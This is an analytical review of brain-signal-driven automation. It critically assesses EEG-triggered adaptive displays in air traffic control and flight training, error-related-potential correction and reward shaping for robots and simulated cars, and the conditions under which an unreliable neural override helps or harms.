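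The classifier produced a new workload estimate eight times a second, and the system averaged these over 30 seconds. The researchers worked with controllers and human-factors experts to choose 30 seconds, as a compromise between following workload closely and not changing the screen too often. They used one threshold for each student instead of a pair, so only the averaging limited rapid switching.

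When the index rose above the threshold, four things changed on the radar screen:

- The system showed only critical alerts.
- When a pilot called on the radio, that aircraft's label turned blue and stayed blue until the controller moved the pointer over it.
- A warning of a possible collision appeared as a box shrinking around the aircraft's label, where normally the label's colour blinked.
- Aircraft that would not cross the controller's sector disappeared from view.

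The students still controlled every aircraft. The system took over none of their tasks and only made the relevant aircraft easier to find. This is a cautious kind of adaptive automation, because a false alarm does little more than change the controller's display.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios in random order, one with the adaptive display and one without it. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The display changes came on more often in heavy traffic, as the designers intended. Without the adaptive display, the EEG index was significantly higher in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but with it the index did not differ significantly between the two.

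The students also worked faster with the adaptive display, as measured by their average time for seven interface operations, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector, adjusted for the number of aircraft they had accepted. This is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but it doesn't show whether they kept aircraft safely apart. Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower with the system on, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the system had no effect).

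The evidence is weaker than the list of positive results suggests. Aricò and colleagues ran seven statistical tests, and the four significant results had *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.045. The standard Bonferroni correction for seven tests would require a *p*-value below about 0.007, which none of them reached. The evidence that workload fell is also partly circular, because the researchers measured workload with the same EEG index that switched the display on.

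A simpler display that always highlights the calling aircraft and hides irrelevant ones might help regardless of the controller's brain activity. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could reduce workload too far and make performance worse. That is plausible for automation that takes work away, but less convincing for a clearer collision warning. They did not test a permanently improved display, so the experiment can't show that the EEG contributed anything.

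### Giving work back to a controller who is losing focus

Di Flumeri and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, falling vigilance. They expected future controllers mostly to watch automation work, so they built a system that gave controllers something to do when their vigilance dropped. Fourteen professional controllers from ENAV, Italy's air navigation provider, took part at the University of Bologna. Their average age was 45. They supervised simulated traffic based on real data from Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute session.

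The simulator had two levels of automation:

| | High automation | Low automation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting an aircraft into the sector | System does it | Controller does it |
| Predicted conflict between aircraft | System resolves it | System highlights it and the controller must act |
| Aircraft the controller has not looked at for some time | No prompt | System highlights it |
| Questions about current traffic | None | Appear on the screen |
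| Size of the sector | Standard | Larger |

Every five minutes, the system checked the EEG-based vigilance scores from the preceding period. It switched to low automation if the scores had been mostly low and returned to high automation if they had been high. The automation level could change at most eight times in a session, which prevented rapid switching. But a controller could lose focus for several minutes before the system responded.

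Each controller worked one session with this system and one with automation fixed at the high level. The average vigilance score was 0.51 with the adaptive system and 0.42 without it, on a scale where 1 meant high vigilance. The classifier labelled 39% of the time as "low vigilance" with the adaptive system, compared with 60% under fixed automation. Between the first and last five minutes, vigilance fell by 21% in the adaptive session and by 50% in the fixed one. The differences in average score and time at low vigilance were statistically much stronger than those in the Toulouse study.

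It is less certain that the score measured vigilance. To calibrate the classifier, each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers labelled the first five minutes, which included two questions about the traffic, "high vigilance" and the last five "low vigilance". Vigilance probably fell over that time, but electrode contact may also have worsened, and the classifier could have learned signs of elapsed time. Low automation also made the controllers click, search and answer questions. The EEG of a person working with their hands differs from that of a person watching, so the score may have risen because the controllers were more active, whether or not they were more alert to an unexpected fault.

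Eye tracking offers some independent support. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session (p = 0.045), but under low automation they had to accept aircraft by hand, which requires looking at them. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second, 4.3 compared with 4.6. The researchers interpret this as more careful looking, although an increase could just as easily have been interpreted as more active monitoring.

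Questionnaires showed no significant difference in mind-wandering or workload between the adaptive and fixed sessions. Average workload ratings were somewhat higher in the adaptive session (43) than in the fixed one (38), as would be expected from a system that adds work.

Di Flumeri and colleagues reported no measure of performance, because controllers have almost nothing to do while full automation is running. That reason is sound, but the study leaves out the most important result, which is whether controllers notice when the automation fails and take over successfully. Controllers are kept in the loop to do this, and a planned failure late in each session would have tested whether they could.

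The researchers also acknowledge that they needed a comparison with low automation at random times. They expected this to slow the decline in vigilance, but less than well-timed changes would, and the experiment did not measure the difference. Both air traffic studies used a patented classifier from the same Rome group. Several of the group's members were affiliated with BrainSigns, a university spin-off company, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

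### Adjusting the difficulty of flight training

The same kind of loop can make a training exercise easier or harder. Van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* with 15 Royal Netherlands Air Force pilots who were early in their training. Half of them had flown 35 hours or less. The pilots wore an EEG cap and a virtual-reality headset while they practised either slowing the aircraft in straight and level flight or making a full turn at constant altitude.

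The flights had five levels of difficulty, from clear weather to heavy fog with a sloping bank of cloud that looked like the horizon. In one condition the pilots went through levels 1 to 5 in order. In the other they started at level 3, and after each two-minute trial the software classified their workload. If it was low, the next trial was one level harder, and if it was high, the next trial was one level easier. Each pilot did both conditions, with a different manoeuvre in each, and did not know how the conditions differed.

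The brain-driven sequence made no significant difference to flight performance, workload, engagement or simulator sickness. The trial had only 15 pilots, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. The confidence interval for the effect on flight performance ran from zero to 29% of the variation left after accounting for other factors.

The classifier may also have been too weak to test the idea fairly. The team had trained it on six other pilots, using an added listening task to raise their workload, and did not calibrate it to the new group. It may have learned to recognise the extra listening, whereas the new trials changed what pilots could see. For five of the 15 pilots, its output never varied in either condition, so their "adaptive" training followed a fixed sequence. A pilot always labelled "low" would have flown levels 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and one always labelled "high" would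 have flown 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

Ten pilots said they preferred the adaptive version, but only after an interviewer had explained what it did. One liked it because it was unpredictable, as in a real aircraft. A random order would have the same appeal, so van Weelden and colleagues recommend that future trials include a sham condition, in which the difficulty appears to adapt but follows a fixed or random order. A trial of training should also test the pilots later on a common task, because exercises that produce good scores at the time do not necessarily teach the most.

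### Who approves the handover

In all these experiments, the system made changes without the operator's approval. It could instead suggest a change and let the operator decide. US Army researchers Vogl, Atchley and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report. They tested 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours.

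The software triggered handovers using a model of the task called IMPRINT rather than brain activity, because the researchers did not think turning noisy physiological signals into reliable actions was technically feasible yet. IMPRINT assigns a workload score to each combination of things the operator has to do at once. The team modelled 192 combinations in advance, and the software looked up the score as the scenario unfolded. It also projected workload five seconds ahead, using the scenario file, which specified what would happen next. The aviators wore a heart monitor and sat in front of an eye tracker, but only to measure the effects of the handovers.

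The aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. When modelled workload crossed an upper "red line", the system chose the job whose automation would help most. In the voluntary condition, a switch turned red to suggest automating that job, or green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided. In the forced condition, the system made the change itself, and the aviator could not refuse or reverse it. The researchers also compared a "transparent" display, which had an extra panel with the workload estimate and thresholds, with an "opaque" one that showed only the switches.

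The simulator froze from time to time, and operators answered questions about the situation. The averages below include scores from 0 to 1 for each of three kinds of question, along with other measures.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Perception of current details | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
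| Projection of what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Viewing time on the fuel job while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Voluntary handovers clearly improved comprehension with either display. Part of the advantage may come from people remembering their own actions. One comprehension question was about which jobs had been automated in the previous round, which is easier to answer for people who handed over the jobs themselves. Perception of current details was significantly worse with voluntary handovers, perhaps because deciding on each suggestion took attention away from the instruments.

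Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handovers improved the calibration of trust. Their evidence is mostly that aviators spent less time watching jobs they had handed over, a result that was significant on its own only for the fuel job. The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants, but the automation's performance stayed at about 80% throughout. The experiment therefore could not distinguish well-calibrated trust from complacency about a system that was often wrong.

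The report's other main claim is that transparent displays raised workload. The researchers found that the display had a significant effect on a statistical combination of ten workload measures (p = 0.002), but the averages do not show that transparency raised workload. Multitasking efficiency and warning-light scores were higher with the transparent display, and workload ratings hardly differed. The team had reversed the sign of the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and confusion over that reversal may explain the contradiction. The report also says that projection was better with opaque displays, although the averages for projection were far higher with transparent ones.

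The case for hiding the system's reasoning from pilots is therefore weak. In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues recommended that automation explain why it is taking or giving up control, and these averages are not a good reason to abandon that advice.

The case for asking the pilot first is stronger, but the experiment compared two extremes. A system could act by itself and still let the pilot reverse the change at once, which would spare the pilot a decision without removing control. Asking also fails when the pilot is unconscious or too overloaded to notice a red switch, which is when a brain-based monitor might be most useful. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies, with a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to resume control.

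Requiring the operator's consent would also make a misread signal less disruptive in an EEG-triggered system, because a false alarm would light a switch without moving a task. None of the brain-driven experiments here tested that arrangement.

### What the brain signal adds

An operator who does better with an EEG-driven system may be benefiting from the extra help, from the variety, or from help at the right time. Even good timing need not come from the brain. Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

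| The EEG-driven system beats... | What that would show | Who made the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptive aid | The whole package helps | Aricò and colleagues; Di Flumeri and colleagues |
| The same aid at random or borrowed times | Timing matters | Prinzel; Wilson and Russell |
| The same aid all the time | Removing the aid matters | None of these teams |
| A fixed schedule | Adapting to the person matters | van Weelden and colleagues, who found no difference |
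| The same aid, triggered by task data | The physiological signal adds something | None of these teams |

The best evidence for timing comes from simple laboratory tasks, and the most realistic studies have the weakest comparisons. In the Toulouse simulator, the easy and hard periods differed in traffic, and the software already had data on how many aircraft were in the sector and how many instructions they needed. A rule that switched on the improved display above a certain number of aircraft would have done so in the hard period without an EEG cap, calibration session or 30-second average. In Bologna, vigilance declined steadily with time under fixed automation, so giving controllers some manual work every 15 minutes might have achieved much of the same effect.

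Aricò and colleagues prefer brain signals because they are available continuously and require no extra task or response from the operator. Di Flumeri and colleagues add that performance visibly declines only after the operator is impaired, and that a supervisor of a highly automated system produces hardly any performance to measure. This is the best argument for EEG, but it applies more to bored supervisors than to overloaded controllers, because a computer can record an overloaded controller's late replies and growing queue of aircraft. Even for supervisors, a gaze-tracking camera like the one the Bologna team ran throughout its study may provide some of the same information with much less equipment.

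Task data have limits too. The Army's model worked well as a trigger partly because it was given the script, which no real flight provides. It also gave every aviator the same score for the same combination of jobs. But traffic that bores a veteran controller may overwhelm a trainee, and traffic that a controller can usually manage may be too much after a bad night's sleep. A brain signal could help by detecting such differences. Wilson and Russell found a larger benefit from individual settings, which suggests that the differences matter, though a designer can also set a separate traffic threshold for each controller.

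The trigger could also combine EEG with traffic indicators. Aricò and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Abbass and colleagues, in which a set of rules used both to decide when four controllers needed help. The controllers felt that they performed better with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger study could test the same rules with and without the EEG, giving rested and tired controllers identical traffic. Any benefit from the EEG should appear in the tired controllers, because a traffic count cannot distinguish them from the rested ones.

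## Correcting and training a machine with the brain's response to its mistakes

Adaptive automation responds to states that build up over minutes, such as overload or boredom. An error-related potential (ErrP) follows a single event within a fraction of a second, so a machine could use the signal to undo the action that provoked it or to learn which actions to avoid. Researchers have tried both, mostly with robot arms and simulated vehicles.

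### One trial with the Baxter robot

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, describe a 2017 experiment by researchers at MIT and Boston University. A volunteer in an EEG cap sat half a metre from Baxter, a commercial robot, and watched it reach for one of two objects. Each trial ran as follows:

1. A light showed the volunteer which object was the right one.
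2. Baxter chose at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and swung its arm sideways towards its choice. The arm lifted off a switch, which recorded the exact moment the movement began.
3. The system collected EEG for the next 800 milliseconds.
4. A classifier took 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether the recording contained an ErrP.
5. If it found none, Baxter went on to reach for the object. If it found one, Baxter switched to the other object, and the face on its screen changed from neutral to embarrassed.

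The volunteer only had to judge silently whether the choice was right.

The cap had 48 electrodes, but the classifier used only the nine over the centre of the head, where error-related activity is concentrated. The researchers chose the decision threshold that minimised this cost:

$$\text{cost} = \sqrt{0.7\,m^2 + 0.3\,f^2}$$

Here *m* is the share of errors the classifier missed and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Misses count for more because a missed robot error could injure someone.

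Twelve people took part, and only one had used an EEG system before. Seven watched the robot, knowing that their EEG would not affect it. The other five controlled it, but the researchers left out one who had done the task in a meditative state, so the closed-loop results come from four people. Each of the four first did a block of 50 trials to train the classifier.

The researchers later re-analysed the closed-loop recordings using all of each person's trials, and the classifier was right 64.2% of the time. They estimated chance at 56.5% by shuffling the "error" and "no error" labels and rerunning the analysis. The live classifier did worse than the offline one because it had fewer trials to learn from.

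With only two objects, Baxter ends up at the right one whenever the classifier is right, so the classifier's 64.2% accuracy is also the share of trials that would end correctly. That is lower than the 70% Baxter was programmed to achieve without supervision, so acting on the classifier's output would have made the robot less accurate in this task. Whether such a classifier is worth acting on also depends on how much harm its misses and false alarms do.

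For the seven people who only watched, accuracy was 65.1% and chance was 58.9%. That chance level is suspiciously high, because Baxter was wrong half the time in seven of the eight watching sessions, so a classifier trained on shuffled labels should have scored about 50%. The excess probably comes from tuning the classifier on the same data used to test it. The gap between accuracy and chance is therefore more reliable than accuracy alone, and it was only 6 to 8 points in both groups.

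### When the robot disobeys

When the classifier raised a false alarm, the volunteer saw Baxter switch from the correct object to the wrong one. When the classifier missed an error, the volunteer saw the robot continue towards the wrong object. In both cases the robot did the opposite of what the volunteer wanted, and the volunteer's brain often responded a second time. This second response was about twice as large as the first and had a more consistent shape across people.

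The response to these second errors was also easier to detect. Offline, a classifier identified them with 74.0% accuracy (chance 58.2%). Accuracy was 86.5% (chance 58.4%) when Baxter's first choice had been correct, and 83.5% (chance 73.2%) when it had been wrong. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues suggest that the response is stronger because the volunteer is actively engaged and expects the robot to obey.

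What the volunteers saw could also explain the result. When Baxter had first chosen correctly, its arm changed course and its face turned embarrassed only after a false alarm. A classifier could identify those trials from the volunteer's response to the swerving arm and new face, even if the volunteer did not care about being disobeyed. When Baxter had first chosen wrongly and then disobeyed, it carried on and its face stayed neutral. The classifier beat chance by only 10 points when the first choice was wrong, compared with 28 when it was correct. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the smaller number of such trials, but data from four people are not enough to settle the question.

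A robot could use the second response to reverse a mistaken correction, but the team tested this only on recordings. A live version would need more EEG after the first decision, and a fast-moving arm may reach its target before that EEG is collected.

### Adding hand gestures

The team's 2018 follow-up gave the volunteer a more reliable way to intervene. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had Baxter move a power drill to one of three points on a mock aircraft fuselage. Electrodes on the volunteer's forearms measured muscle activity, so the volunteer could move the selection to the next point by flicking the right hand left or right. If the EEG classifier detected an ErrP, the robot stopped and waited for a gesture. Otherwise it continued, but the volunteer could still interrupt it with a gesture at any time.

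Seven untrained people used the system for about 150 trials each. The researchers had trained both classifiers on other people's data, so nobody needed an EEG calibration session. Baxter's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials and its final choice in 97.3%.

The gestures account for almost all of that improvement. With three targets, an ErrP cannot show which of the other two is correct, so every correction needed a gesture. The EEG classifier was also accurate in only 54% of trials, and its accuracy was about the same whether Baxter had chosen correctly or not. If Baxter's first choice were correct in about 70 of 100 trials, such a classifier would stop the robot for about 16 of the 30 wrong choices and, needlessly, for about 32 of the 70 correct ones. The volunteer would have to catch the other 14 errors with a gesture.

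The muscle sensors were far more reliable. They detected 65.8% of left gestures and 85.2% of right gestures, and falsely detected a gesture only 17 times in about five hours. Volunteers could repeat a gesture that went undetected. In most of the few trials that still ended at the wrong target, the system had detected no gesture.

The brain signal doesn't seem to have saved time either. Trials took 8.2 seconds longer than uninterrupted ones when the EEG stopped the robot and the volunteer then chose a target, and 5.6 seconds longer when the volunteer interrupted the robot by gesture alone. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways.

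DelPreto and colleagues kept the EEG classifier unchanged throughout, partly so that it would make mistakes that gestures could correct. They showed that a second channel can compensate for a weak one, but they did not test gestures alone, so they could not show that the EEG added anything.

EEG could still be useful if the classifier were much better, because it can respond sooner. The system recognised a gesture about 1.1 seconds after the hand began to move, whereas the EEG decision came about 0.8 seconds after the robot moved, before many people would have started a gesture. But much of the gesture delay came from having to record the whole movement with the muscle sensors before recognising it, a delay that a stop button doesn't have.

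### Cars and hazardous sites

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Zhang, Chavarriaga and others that detected ErrPs in people driving on real roads. The software classified the responses during the drive, but the car did not act on the results. The published evidence from real driving therefore concerns detection and can't show that a car would be safer if it used the signal.

Traffic also has no equivalent of the switch that recorded exactly when the robot's action began in the Baxter experiments. A detector for continuous movement has to search the EEG without knowing when a mistake occurred. In *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chen and Lin describe an experiment that did this with a robot arm. Lopes-Dias and colleagues halted the arm at unexpected moments while a person was controlling it, detected the ErrP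 live, and used it to help guide the arm to its target.

Oklahoma State University's March announcement, *OSU research uses brain signals to improve robot decision-making* (2026), describes a system being developed for remotely controlled robots in places such as nuclear sites and the deep sea. When the operator's EEG shows an ErrP, the robot can slow down, stop or hand control back. The decoder first learns patterns common to many people and then adjusts to each new user, which should shorten calibration.

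The project, led by Hemanth Manjunatha, also sets limits on the robot in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for rules about how quantities may change over time. A rule might be "if an ErrP arrives, the arm must slow to a tenth of its speed within half a second". Engineers can prove that a controller obeys such a rule, but the proof doesn't cover the decoder. If the decoder misses the ErrP, the rule never takes effect. Other rules, such as "never come within 20 centimetres of the pipe", would work without EEG, so a fair test would have to separate the benefit of the rules from that of the brain signal.

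The announcement does not include the number of participants, the decoding accuracy or the accident rate. In it, the team promises to release all its data, models and code, which would let others check the system's performance.

Decoding an operator's brain signals may correct a machine's error only slightly sooner than the operator's hand could. Manjunatha argues that the brain reacts to an error faster than a person can move a hand to fix it, and the brain's response did begin to show about 200 milliseconds after Baxter moved. But Baxter had to wait more than 800 milliseconds to act on that response, because the classifier needed the whole recording. Yiu and colleagues' pilots took about as long to touch a tablet when flying with the autopilot alone, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

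### Treating the signal as a clue

The 2017 Baxter system acted on every output of its classifier. A machine could instead treat each output as uncertain evidence and combine it with earlier outputs and its own sensor data. Wang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot searching an 11-by-11 grid for a target it could detect only in its own square or an adjacent one. The person watching saw the whole map, so a move away from the target would look like a mistake.

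The researchers trained the robot with simulated feedback. After each step, the program gave the robot a 1 if it had moved further from the target and a 0 otherwise, but sometimes deliberately gave the wrong number. The robot's neural network had a memory, so it could weigh a series of unreliable signals. When the signal was right more than 80% of the time, the robot learned to change direction as soon as it received a 1. When the signal was less reliable, it waited for more evidence.

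Training on imperfect signals made a large difference when the feedback was poor. When the feedback was right 70% of the time, a robot trained this way needed about 27 steps to reach the target. A robot trained on perfect signals needed about 40, because it treated every false alarm as a real mistake. Designers who know their decoder's error rate should therefore train the machine with errors at that rate.

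The live test began with 16 people. Two could not finish because of battery problems. Of the other 14, seven scored below 70% accuracy in calibration and did not continue, because a less accurate signal had hardly helped in simulation. The remaining seven steered the robot with live EEG through 19 runs on each of two maps.

On the open map, the robot reached the target within 60 steps in 81.2% of runs, compared with 79.7% for a simulated robot with no brain signal. The difference is about two runs out of 133. On the map with obstacles, the gain was much larger, from 69.4% to 85.0%. According to the paper's abstract, robots finished 14.9% faster with real users, but the detailed results show 12.4% and 8.4% fewer steps, counting only successful runs.

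These gains apply to the half of the volunteers whose signals the software could read. Wang and colleagues also did not test having people press a key whenever the robot went the wrong way. In their simulations, the robot needed about 10 steps when the feedback was always right. An attentive person with a key would probably come close to that, whereas the robot with live EEG took more than 20 steps even in its successful runs.

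### Turning the response into a reward

In Wang's system the person has to keep wearing the cap, because the robot uses the signal to choose each move. If the signal trains the robot instead, the robot can later work alone.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. In many robot tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that the robot receives one only when it finishes the task or hits something. An ErrP could tell it much sooner that a movement was wrong. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use this formula:

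$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward from the task, *p* is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the person saw a mistake, and α sets the weight of the brain signal. Suppose α is 0.3. If the decoder gives a 90% probability of an ErrP, the robot's reward changes by 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.12. If the probability is 20%, the reward rises by 0.09. A probability of 50% means that the decoder's output favors neither possibility, so the reward doesn't change.

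If the person looks away, *p* may stay near zero, and the robot then earns almost the full bonus for whatever it does.

Random decoding errors eventually average out, but this takes far more repetitions with a poor decoder. Suppose a robot has to learn which of two actions is wrong, and a decoder flags 80% of wrong actions and 20% of right ones. About four examples of each action are enough for the expected difference in flagging rates to reach twice its standard error. With a decoder like the one in the drilling experiment, which flags 54% of wrong actions and 46% of right ones, the robot needs about 310 examples of each.

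A person would soon tire of judging every step a machine takes in training. In Wang's live experiment each step took about three seconds, so judging 150,000 steps, a modest number for training a simulated robot arm, would take about 125 hours. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reuse brain data so that nobody has to wear a cap throughout training. Live training is possible in smaller tasks. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Su Kyoung Kim and others in which a robot used error-related potentials (ErrPs) to learn what a person's gestures meant.

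### Training robot arms with recorded EEG

Two studies from Korea University used recordings from the same public collection, in which 12 people had watched a real robot make mistakes. The first, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, July 2025), trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles, including a lemon and a cereal box. The brain-based reward was 1 − *p*, which differs from the later formula only by a constant at each step.

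In the last third of training, the arm never succeeded when it learned from sparse rewards alone. It succeeded 39% of the time with the brain-based reward and 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path. Kim and colleagues call these two results comparable, but a gap of 15 percentage points is substantial. The arm's movements were also no more direct with the brain-based reward than with sparse rewards alone.

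The November study, by Kim, Shin and Jang, trained an arm on a similar task for longer and varied the weight of the brain signal:

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (task reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

Performance appears to improve with a moderate weight and worsen with a large one. At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but rarely completed the task, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it had become overcautious. They also conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but collisions increased at 0.1 and 0.2. Success rates varied so widely (standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points) that small differences between the rows mean little.

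The best weight in the July study was 0.7, the highest the team tried. The two studies may have scaled their task rewards differently, so their weights are not directly comparable. But a designer evidently can't copy a weight from one task to another. Finding the right weight takes repeated training runs and an independent measure of success, and the designer could also use that measure to reward the robot.

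A more serious problem is that the 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Both papers describe feeding the recordings to the decoder in step with the simulation, but neither explains how the software matched a recorded response to what the arm had just done. If it supplied an "error" recording whenever the arm moved badly, then a programmed rule had already identified the bad movement, and the EEG only added noise to the rule's output. If it supplied recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward did not reflect any human judgement of the arm.

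The two studies can show how a learning program copes with a noisy reward, but not that a person's reactions would teach a robot arm to work better. Neither study reports shuffling the recordings, which would have been a useful control because the rewards would have kept the same range but had no connection with the arm's movements.

### Training a simulated car on predicted responses

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by training a network to predict the brain's response from what the driver saw. They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and kept the data from 20. Most of the analysis concerns a car that had to react when the car it was following braked without warning.

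The drivers' EEG showed a P300 after the car ahead began to brake. The P300 was larger when drivers had to brake themselves than when software controlled the speed. The researchers labelled the half of the trials with the stronger responses as strong and the other half as weak. Their network predicted these labels from simplified images of the scene with 82% accuracy.

At each step of reinforcement learning, the car lost up to one point in proportion to the predicted probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one for standing almost still, and earned a reward for keeping a sensible gap. Because the prediction came from images, nobody had to wear a cap during this training, and the penalty could come before an accident.

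The researchers trained five cars with each method and tested them in towns they had not driven in before. The driving score, out of 100, combines distance completed with penalties for collisions. In the braking test, cars with the predicted brain response averaged 79, compared with 16 for plain reinforcement learning. In a left turn across traffic, the averages were 57 and 45.

The closest competing method used a reward model trained without brain data, on 2,000 choices made by three people who spent about 10 hours picking the better of two short driving clips. Cars trained with this model scored 66 in the braking test and 49 in the left turn. The brain-based method scored higher, but the five cars in each group varied so much (79 ± 31 compared with 66 ± 39 in braking) that the difference could easily be chance. Only the improvement over plain reinforcement learning in the braking test is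 clearly larger than this variation.

The brain data may not be responsible even for that. The predicted response works as a warning that the scene ahead is dangerous, and the simulator already contained the other car's speed, distance and braking. A network trained to predict sudden braking from the same images might have given an equally good penalty. Zhuang and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they acknowledge that their predictor is specific to the scenario that produced it.

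None of the three studies used live feedback:

| | Kim and colleagues, July 2025 | Kim and colleagues, November 2025 | Zhuang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Simulated robot arm | Simulated robot arm | Simulated car |
| People who supplied EEG | 12 | 12, from the same collection | 20 |
| Source of the feedback | Recordings of people watching a real robot | Recordings of people watching a real robot | Responses predicted from images |
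| Plain baseline | 0% success | 22% success | Score of 16 (braking), 45 (left turn) |
| With brain-based reward | 39% | 37% at the best weight | 79 and 57 |
| Strongest rival without EEG | 54%, hand-designed reward | None | 66 and 49, human comparisons of clips |

### Surprise, disagreement and error

A machine that stops or learns because of an ErrP treats the response as a sign that it has made a mistake. This was reasonable in most of these experiments because the researchers told the person the right answer in advance. A light showed the volunteers watching Baxter the correct target, and Wang's volunteers could see where the robot had to go, so whenever volunteers in either experiment disagreed with the robot, it was wrong.

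A pilot or surgeon has no such light to show the right answer. If a pilot has misread the altitude and the autopilot corrects it, the pilot may see the correction as a mistake and produce an ErrP. The decoder could then read the pilot's reaction correctly and still cause the aircraft to reverse the right action. An ErrP can therefore reveal at most what the operator believes, and experiments that tell the operator the answer overstate how often that belief is correct.

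Surprise is harder to separate from error, because machines that work well make few mistakes and rare events are surprising. The Baxter data provide a partial test, because in most sessions where people only watched, the robot was wrong as often as it was right. The classifier still beat chance by about 6 points, which suggests the response does not depend only on mistakes being rare. But the margin was small and came from only seven people, so surprise could still explain much of the response.

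Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that expectation matters. When their robot made several wrong moves in a row, the brain's response shrank over the first four. They suggest that people had begun to expect less of the robot, so its mistakes surprised them less. The response grew again after the fifth, which the researchers could not explain. If the early decline is typical, the signal weakens just when a machine keeps failing and most needs correction. The same problem would arise at the start of a robot's training, when nearly everything it does is wrong.

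Researchers sometimes use the idea of error loosely, as in the driving study. Zhuang and colleagues present their method as a development of ErrP-based training, but their drivers were reacting to another car's braking, not to a machine's mistake. The P300 marked an urgent event that required action, and the car learned to avoid situations likely to provoke a P300. That may be a sensible goal, but it does not teach the car what its passengers consider a driving error.

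Preferences raise a similar difficulty. The July robot-arm study proposes that ErrPs could teach an arm to keep as far from obstacles as people would like. But its recordings came from people who saw a robot violate expected behaviour, and the researchers judged the arm's path against one they had defined in advance. The study did not test whether a person produces a readable ErrP when an arm merely passes closer to a glass than they would like.

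An experiment could test whether the brain signal reflects error or surprise by making correct actions rare in some sessions and common in others, and by sometimes giving the volunteer the wrong answer. A decoder that detects real errors should respond to wrong actions even when they are common, and should ignore correct actions that are unexpected. Confusing surprise with error matters most in training. It does little harm if a robot only pauses for a moment, but a robot that loses reward every time it surprises someone will learn to be predictable. An aircraft trained that way could learn to avoid sudden evasive turns when its pilot does not see the need for them.

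## When an unreliable neural override helps and when it does harm

A neural override stops, reverses or hands over an automated action when software decodes a sign of error in the operator's brain activity. The decoders in the robot experiments missed some errors and flagged some correct actions. Whether such a decoder is reliable enough to act on depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. If the machine is usually right, the override has far more chances to disrupt a correct action than to catch an error.

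### The break-even point

Suppose a machine chooses between two options and errs with probability *e*. The detector has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, and the override reverses every action it flags. It then corrects a share *eh* of all actions and spoils a share (1 − *e*)*f*. Reversal therefore helps only if

$$e\,h > (1-e)\,f, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

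Take a machine that errs 30% of the time and a detector with *h* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.3. In 100 actions, the override corrects 21 of the 30 errors and spoils 21 of the 70 correct actions, so the machine ends up exactly as accurate as before. The better the machine, the harder the condition is to meet:

| Machine's error rate | *h*/*f* must exceed | Highest useful false-alarm rate if *h* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
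| 30% | 2.3 | 30% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.07% |

At a 1% error rate, the detector that left accuracy unchanged in the earlier example would cut it from 99% to 70%. In 1,000 actions, it would correct 7 of the 10 errors but spoil 297 of the 990 correct actions.

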